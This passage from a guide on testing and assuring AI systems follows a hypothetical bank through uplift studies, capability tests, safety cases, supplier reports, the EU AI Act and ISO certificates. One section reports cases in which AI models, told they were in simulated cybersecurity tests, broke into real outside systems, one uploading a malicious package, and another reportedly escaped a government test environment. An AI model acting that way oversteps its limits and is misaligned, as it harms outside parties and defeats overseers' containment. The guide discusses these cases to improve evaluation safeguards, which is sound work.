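The result was also soon out of date. Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5 in June. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, reports that the two models matched on three new ranges, though neither completed the hardest one. A bank that never deploys a Kimi model should still read such assessments, because they measure the capabilities of models its attackers can download.

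### What people do with the system

A model that does well when tested alone may not help the person using it. A human uplift study, the subject of NIST's latest draft, measures how much a system improves people's performance compared with what they could do without it, for example with an internet search. Researchers randomly assign people or tasks to a group with the AI or a group without it, then compare the results. They can use the same design to test whether a model makes a novice more dangerous.

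In an early-2025 trial, METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on their own open-source projects and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to make them 24% faster. They took 19% longer with it, but afterwards still believed it had saved them time. Those figures are out of date because the tools have improved greatly, and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) covers work on a longer replication. But the trial is still a good reason to measure how much AI helps users instead of asking them.

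An open-world evaluation gives an agent a long, loosely specified task in real or realistic surroundings, where there may be no answer key, and people study what the agent did. The International Network describes this as an emerging field. The research organisation Epoch AI ran a similar test using its own employees' work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models, including the two that led Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, met its standard for employees. This result covers only one organisation's work and standard. Such tests can reveal problems that nobody thought to put in a benchmark, but they are slow, hard to repeat and usually cover few cases.

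NIST's ARIA pilot (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), launched in 2024, combined three methods. Evaluators sent prepared prompts to each application, red-teamers tried to make it break its rules, and ordinary testers used it as they normally would. The tasks were harmless stand-ins for serious ones. One application had to discuss television series without giving away the plot, which resembles protecting confidential information, and others planned meals or gave travel advice. This design lets evaluators check whether an application that withholds information during scripted tests and attacks also withholds it in casual conversation.

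The bank could run its own field test before a full launch. Suppose it randomly sends 500 customers with disputes to the assistant and 500 to the existing help pages, and 85% of the first group and 80% of the second file a complete claim on time. The 5-point difference has a margin of error of 4.7 points, so the assistant probably helps, but perhaps only slightly. The bank should also look at customers who gave up halfway, because no suite of prepared questions includes them. Staff should check the assistant's replies during the trial, since these customers have money at stake.

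### When a test reaches the real world

Testing for dangerous abilities can itself do harm. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Its September account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

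Anthropic blamed the models' behaviour as well as the set-up. It judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done. A model that wrongly thinks it is in a test may therefore be more dangerous, whereas the usual concern about evaluation awareness is that a model will behave better when it thinks it is being tested.

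Other developers have had similar trouble. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reports breaches involving OpenAI and Meta models. It also cites the US company Frontier Security as saying that Kimi K3 broke out of a British government testing environment.

Before each run, testers should try to reach an outside address from inside the test environment and confirm that they can't, because telling a model that it is in a simulation doesn't keep it from reaching real systems. They should also use passwords that work nowhere else, watch the network traffic and be able to stop the run at once. The bank needs these precautions even for an ordinary test of an assistant that can issue refunds. The test should run on a copy of the payment system with invented customers, because one wrong address in a settings file could send real money.

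### When the bank needs to do this itself

The bank couldn't easily repeat the Kimi K3 assessment. It would need security specialists, a safe range and non-public versions of the US models without their usual safeguards. Even with its tasks and software ready, METR typically needs one to two weeks to evaluate a model, partly because people have to review the runs for cheating.

The bank can usually rely on tests by the developer, a government institute or an organisation such as METR to measure a well-known model's general abilities, such as hacking. The tests should cover the version the bank will use, with tools at least as powerful as the bank's. A low score gives little reassurance if the test is a year old or was run on a predecessor. METR also warns that its published results are not a complete record of the most capable models, so there may be no worrying result only because nobody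 has run the test.

The bank needs its own capability evaluation when it changes what a model can do, for example by training it further, removing its safeguards or connecting it to powerful tools. An outside evaluator can't know what the assistant could do with the bank's customer database, but the bank's engineers can test this in a copy of the system. They can directly ask the assistant to look up a stranger's balance, change an address or raise a refund limit, giving it good instructions and several attempts. If it succeeds at something its job doesn't require, they should remove the permission that made it possible, because an attacker could still exploit the ability if the assistant were only instructed not to use it.

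## Turning results into an assurance claim and checking someone else's

The bank now has test scores, red-team logs and a list of what the assistant could do with its permissions. The risk officer still has to decide whether the assistant may answer dispute questions alone, and needs an argument that connects the results to that decision.

DSIT's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, a catalogue from the UK's science and technology department, defines assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating whether a system meets criteria such as a law, a standard or an organisation's own values. CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025), a UK government blog post, separates testing, which produces evidence, from evaluation, which interprets it, and assurance, which gives people confidence that a system is ready. In fields such as nuclear power, engineers write down the whole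 argument for a system's safety as a "safety case".

### Building the claim

Developers of the most powerful models who sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, promise to send the EU's AI Office a report. The report justifies releasing the model, explains the developer's assumptions about its use and lists foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The Code doesn't apply to the bank, but the same three parts are a useful structure for a much smaller claim.

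The bank first states what the assistant will be used for. It might write that the assistant may answer retail customers' questions in English about disputed card payments without a member of staff reading the answers first. This excludes business customers, other languages and loans, so nobody can later cite the test results for disputes to justify using the assistant for them.

The next part is the system version, which covers the model and its date, its instructions and filters, the documents it searches, and its tools and permissions. The bank should give the combination a single number, such as 3.2, and change it whenever any item changes.

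"Safe and accurate" combines several properties that can fail separately, so the bank splits the claim into parts and attaches evidence to each. It drops any part without evidence or reports it as a gap.

The evidence supports a launch only if next year's questions resemble the ones the bank sampled, the reference answers are right, and the supplier keeps serving the same model. Suppose the assistant gets 97% of familiar disputes right, but 10% of next year's questions concern a new instant-payment service, and it gets only 70% of those right. Its accuracy falls to 0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 70% = 94.3%, below the bank's minimum, although the assistant hasn't changed. The bank should write beside each of these assumptions how it will notice a failure. For the first, staff could count how many questions each month fit none of the suite's categories.

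The bank also lists the known gaps in the testing and what it will do about them. For example, if nobody tested conversations longer than 20 messages, the assistant can pass customers to staff after 20 messages.

Finally, the bank lists the events that would invalidate the claim. Under the Code, developers must update their reports if a model gains new tools or further training, if its use changes materially, or after a serious incident or near miss. The same applies if new developments seriously weaken the case that their tests predict real behaviour. The bank's list would include a new model version, prompt, data source or group of users. After rewording a greeting, the bank might need to rerun only the regression suite, but if it let the system issue refunds, it would need new red-teaming and capability tests.

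The Code requires developers to finish reassessing a deliberate change before releasing it, which is a sensible rule for the bank too. The claim also needs an expiry date, because some changes happen unnoticed. For developers' most capable models, the Code generally requires an updated report at least every six months.

### The bank's completed case

The table shows the evidence for version 3.2 of the assistant. The last row covers the payslip reader, which needs a separate claim. All the numbers are invented.

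| Part of the claim | Fixed suite | Red-teaming | Capability evaluation | Live monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 95% of dispute answers are right | 611 of 630 held-back questions right (97%); one-sided 95% interval starts at 95.6% | Nine wrong answers to confusing questions, now in the regression suite | Nothing, because this part concerns the settings customers get | Six-week trial: 386 of 400 randomly chosen replies right (96.5%) |
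| The assistant can't move money or open other customers' records | None of 120 old attacks worked | Four specialists, 80 hours: six false promises of a refund, no payments, no leaked records | Raised a refund limit in 3 of 10 attempts; 0 of 10 after the bank removed the permission | No payment requests from the assistant in six weeks |
| Customers get equally good help | 200 disputes, each sent under five names: deadline or fee differed in one | Not tested | Nothing | Complete claims from 430 of 500 customers under 65 and 390 of 500 older ones |
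| The payslip reader copies net pay correctly | 970 of 1,000 real photographs right, but only 240 of 300 in a separate night-time set | 14 of 20 edited payslips went unnoticed | Nothing, because the reader has no tools | Staff retyped 200 payslips in the first month; 193 matched |

The accuracy claim has good support because the held-back questions and the trial gave similar results. The trial alone was too small to show that accuracy is at least 95%.

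The best evidence that the assistant can't move money is that it lacks permission to, so the payment system now rejects these requests whatever the assistant writes. Ten failed attempts alone would be compatible with a success rate of up to 26%. The false promises remain a problem, since a customer might rely on one.

The suite and the trial seem to disagree about whether the assistant helps customers equally. In the suite, changing the customer's name almost never changed the deadline or fee the assistant gave. In the trial, older customers filed complete claims less often than younger ones, by 8 percentage points with a margin of error of 4.7. The assistant may not be the cause, as older customers may have just as much trouble with the existing help pages. Until the bank compares the age groups on those pages, it can claim only that names rarely affect the deadline or fee.

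The payslip reader got only 80% of the night photographs right, so staff should check those. The claim must not cover detecting forged payslips, and the bank needs another control for that, such as comparing the net pay with the applicant's bank statements.

The bank could then write the assistant's claim like this:

> Until 30 June, version 3.2 may answer retail customers' English-language questions about disputed card payments without staff review. We expect at least 95% of its answers to be right if the questions resemble last year's. It has no permission to make payments or open other customers' records. Users who try can get it to falsely promise refunds. We have not shown that it helps older customers as well as younger ones. A change to the model, instructions, documents, permissions or group of users suspends this approval until we repeat the relevant tests.

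This is less impressive than "passed", but the risk officer can see what the bank would be accepting, and an auditor can check each sentence.

### Checking a supplier's report

The bank can ask the same questions about a report it receives. The list below starts with the facts that could make the rest irrelevant.

| Question | A good answer | Stop relying on the report if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What use does it support? | A named task, group of users and level of staff review | The use differs from yours and nobody explains why the results carry over |
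| 2. Which system did the testers run? | Dated model, prompt, filters, documents and tools | You can't match it to the product on sale |
| 3. What were the test items? | Their source, number and slices, with examples and a check for contamination | You can't learn how many there were or see any of them |
| 4. How did the testers score the replies? | The exact metric; for a judge model, its error rates against human graders | The result depends on a judge that nobody checked |
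| 5. What are the scores behind the verdict? | Counts for each slice, a margin of error and a threshold set beforehand | There is only a green mark |
| 6. How many versions and runs did the supplier try? | A full count, including discarded runs | The supplier chose the best result and won't disclose the others |
| 7. What failed? | The failures, plus a random sample of other outputs | The supplier won't show any failures, even in confidence |
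| 8. How did attackers test it? | Their access, hours and attempts, and whether they adapted their attacks | The system can move money or see private data and faced only a fixed list of attacks |
| 9. Who paid for the tests, chose them and controlled publication? | Names, contracts and any limits on publication | The supplier conceals its role |
| 10. What has changed since? | A date, a list of changes and the repeated tests | The system has changed materially and nobody has retested it |

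A missing fact matters less if the bank can supply it. Suppose a report gives no margin of error but lists 474 correct answers out of 500, or 94.8%. The bank can calculate a margin of about 1.9 points, apply its own 95% threshold and conclude that the product hasn't been shown to reach it. But if the supplier didn't record which model it tested, the bank can't work that out by calculation.

A convenient minimum for question 7 is the Code of Practice's requirement that developers include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. Five examples can't establish a failure rate, but they may show that the questions are trivial or that the scorer marks nonsense as correct.

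If the bank stops relying on a supplier's report, it can still test the product with its own questions and treat the report as advertising. LatticeFlow AI's "proven secure" announcement would fail question 8 for an assistant with access to customers' accounts, but the filter might still be worth testing.

### What EU law asks for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 15*) sets accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems. Providers must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Systems must perform consistently throughout their lifecycle and resist attacks such as inputs designed to cause mistakes. The article sets no minimum score, which was the difficulty for COMPL-AI.

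These duties don't apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*. The law firm Cooley reports that the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026.

Annex III includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The bank's lawyers will have to decide whether a payslip reader that only copies figures into a loan form counts as part of such a system. The assistant has an earlier deadline. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that the duty to tell customers they are using a chatbot still applied from August 2026.

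Harmonised standards are meant to turn these broad duties into concrete steps. A company that follows one published in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and only one such standard was out by 21 October 2026, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

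That standard, EN 18286, covers quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) connects it to Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. Following EN 18286 therefore gives a provider no presumption that its model meets the accuracy requirement in Article 15.

*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), notes that even the future accuracy standards may be unable to set metrics and thresholds for every system. It says the standards should require providers to show that the metrics and thresholds they chose are appropriate, so the bank would still need an argument like the one above.

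The Code of Practice is more specific about the quality of tests. It requires three properties:

- Internal validity means that the result is accurate within the test itself. Evidence includes large enough samples, repeated runs and keeping test items out of the training data.
- External validity means that the result is a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test. Developers can support this by documenting how the test differs from real use.
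- Reproducibility means that other people get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

A suite can have one of these properties without the others. If the bank's questions are all in tidy English, anyone might be able to reproduce the suite's score exactly, but that score may not predict how the assistant handles hurried messages full of typos. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects practices, from test design to documentation, that may promote all three. Following the Code doesn't create a presumption of conformity, because only harmonised standards can do that.

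### What an ISO certificate covers

A supplier may also show the bank a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001. ISO (2023) describes this as a standard for an organisation's AI management system, which includes its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and corrections. An auditor who certifies the management system doesn't certify any model.

AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explains that a certificate can cover a single department, and that a new company may be able to get one before it is fully operational. The bank should therefore read the certificate's scope, and can ask whether the certifier meets ISO/IEC 42006, the 2025 standard for bodies that audit AI management systems (ISO, 2025).

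AWS tells FMEval users that evaluating a language model "helps you comply" with ISO/IEC 42001 and with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. This is true in a limited sense. Cyberday, a compliance-software vendor, says on its page *AI system verification and validation* that one of the ISO/IEC standard's controls requires an organisation to document how it verifies and validates its AI systems and to specify criteria for doing so. A NIST table links this control to the part of its framework that covers AI testing, identifying incidents and sharing information.

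FMEval results could be part of the evidence for that control, and the bank could also comply using a different tool. But running the default 100 questions doesn't give the bank testing criteria, a risk assessment, an internal audit or a way to correct faults. An auditor may learn more about the management system from a failed test that led to a repair than from a high score that nobody reviewed.

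AWS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* limits the company's certificate to its AI management process for a specified list of services, and warns that customers are not automatically certified by association. A supplier's claim that its assistant is "built on a certified cloud" is therefore no evidence that the assistant works.

Other ISO/IEC documents deal more directly with measurement. TS 4213 covers ways to measure the performance of classification models (ISO, 2022), and appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* lists it as a resource for Article 15. The bank could use TS 4213 for the model that separates payslips from tax forms, but not for free-text answers. A successor, which became a draft international standard in May 2026, adds regression, clustering and recommendation but not free text (ISO, 2026).

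ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 (2021) gives an overview of methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, and ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) covers formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a property holds for every input in a defined range. The bank might try to prove that no colour change of up to two steps alters the reading of a particular payslip photograph. An adversarial search that found no such change would not prove that none exists. The proof would not cover glare or folds, and such proofs are difficult for large networks.

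ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* gives a broader overview of testing AI systems, and other parts of the series cover red-teaming and generative AI. The AIQI Consortium knows of no widely adopted standard that fully covers how to keep performance consistent when a company retrains a model or changes the underlying technology, so the bank will have to rely on its own regression tests.

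### Who pays, who chooses the tests and who may publish

A supplier's own tests can be good evidence because it knows the system best, but it has an interest in the result, and outside testers may share that interest. The Code of Practice counts evaluators as independent only if they have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and are free from its control when they reach conclusions. The definition sets no limit on fees. A tester that earns 80% of its income from a developer depends on it far more than one that earns 2%, so the bank should ask about the share.

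Who chooses the tests also matters, because an independent firm can honestly report flattering results if the developer picks only familiar attacks. Under the Code, developers choose their outside evaluators and must explain the choice. They may go without outside evaluators if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already judged safe, or if they searched properly and found nobody qualified.

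Testers can't find much without adequate access. Under the Code, 20 business days is a suitable minimum for most evaluations, and developers should provide, where appropriate, the model version with the fewest safeguards. After release, developers must give a sufficient number of independent evaluators free access to the model. They may not train on these evaluators' test inputs or the model's replies without permission.

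Companies that sign the Code promise that evaluators who test a released model may also publish what they find. If the evaluators follow the developer's disclosure procedure and meet other conditions, the developer can't retaliate and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days after learning of the findings. The bank would have to put similar terms in its contracts with its own suppliers.

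A related problem is that a testing tool may belong to a company whose models it tests. On 9 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would buy Promptfoo and build its technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for AI agents. It said that more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies trust Promptfoo's tools. Kovacs, in *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo*, reported that the companies had not disclosed the price and that Promptfoo had reportedly been worth $86 million after a July 2025 funding round.

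OpenAI promised to continue the open-source project. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, the founders, Webster and D'Angelo, added that the project would keep supporting "a diverse range of providers and models". These promises are valuable because a bank can inspect open code, keep an old version and run the same tests on a competitor's model. But OpenAI would still influence which attacks the team adds next and how quickly the tool supports a rival's new features. If OpenAI's engineers also use Promptfoo to find and fix faults, its systems may do better on Promptfoo's tests than on attacks that nobody at OpenAI has seen.

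None of this is evidence that Promptfoo favours OpenAI. A bank comparing OpenAI with a competitor can reduce the risk by fixing the tool's version and repeating the most important attacks with another tool or a human team.

Official catalogues of testing tools provide no independent check either, so a supplier that advertises a listing has shown only that its tool is included. DSIT warns that including a case study in its portfolio "does not represent a government endorsement" of the technique or the organisation. The OECD states that the tools in its catalogue are "not vetted or endorsed" by the OECD or its members. Its entry for Citadel Lens describes the product and its makers' experience but lists no use cases.

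### A common floor

Standard suites can still protect buyers who have no testing team. If every supplier has to run the same tests, none can report only the ones it passes, and a small bank can compare products without writing hundreds of questions. CDDO describes a UK framework that offers departments a shared baseline and lets them choose further tests based on the type of system and its risk.

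Civil-society groups also support a common framework. In the *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other US organisations welcomed NIST's effort to make evaluations valid and reproducible. Their main criticism is that the draft gives too little guidance on testing for discrimination.

NFHA had tried the draft on language models that recommend homes to buyers. It concluded that the highest-stakes decisions come at the start, when testers define what to measure, so a well-run evaluation can still miss the most important harms. Manual checks also found hallucinations and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed. The letter doesn't say how often these failures occurred.

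The groups want tests for two kinds of discrimination in areas such as lending and housing. Disparate treatment means that people get different outputs for otherwise identical inputs because of a characteristic such as race. The bank tested for this by changing customers' names. Disparate impact can occur even when the system applies the same rule to everyone. For example, if the payslip reader often misreads slips from small employers, and recent immigrants are more likely to work for small employers, it could delay immigrants' loans more often without using any information about nationality.

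The letter also calls for results by group, human review, red-teaming, field tests, monitoring after launch, and advice on what to do when an evaluation finds harm. It recommends a contingency plan in case a supplier withdraws the judge model an evaluation depends on.

Some of these requests go beyond automated benchmarks. NIST could reasonably cover field tests in another document, but a tester who treats the guidance as a complete procedure would miss what field tests reveal. The criticism about objectives applies directly to the benchmark guidance, because people have to decide whether to look for discrimination before they choose a benchmark.

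The groups warn that developers often optimise for whatever an evaluation framework measures. Developers could also do this with the public lending and housing benchmarks the groups propose. A bank could use such a benchmark to reject clearly unsuitable products, then test the rest on private payslips from the employers and customer groups it serves.
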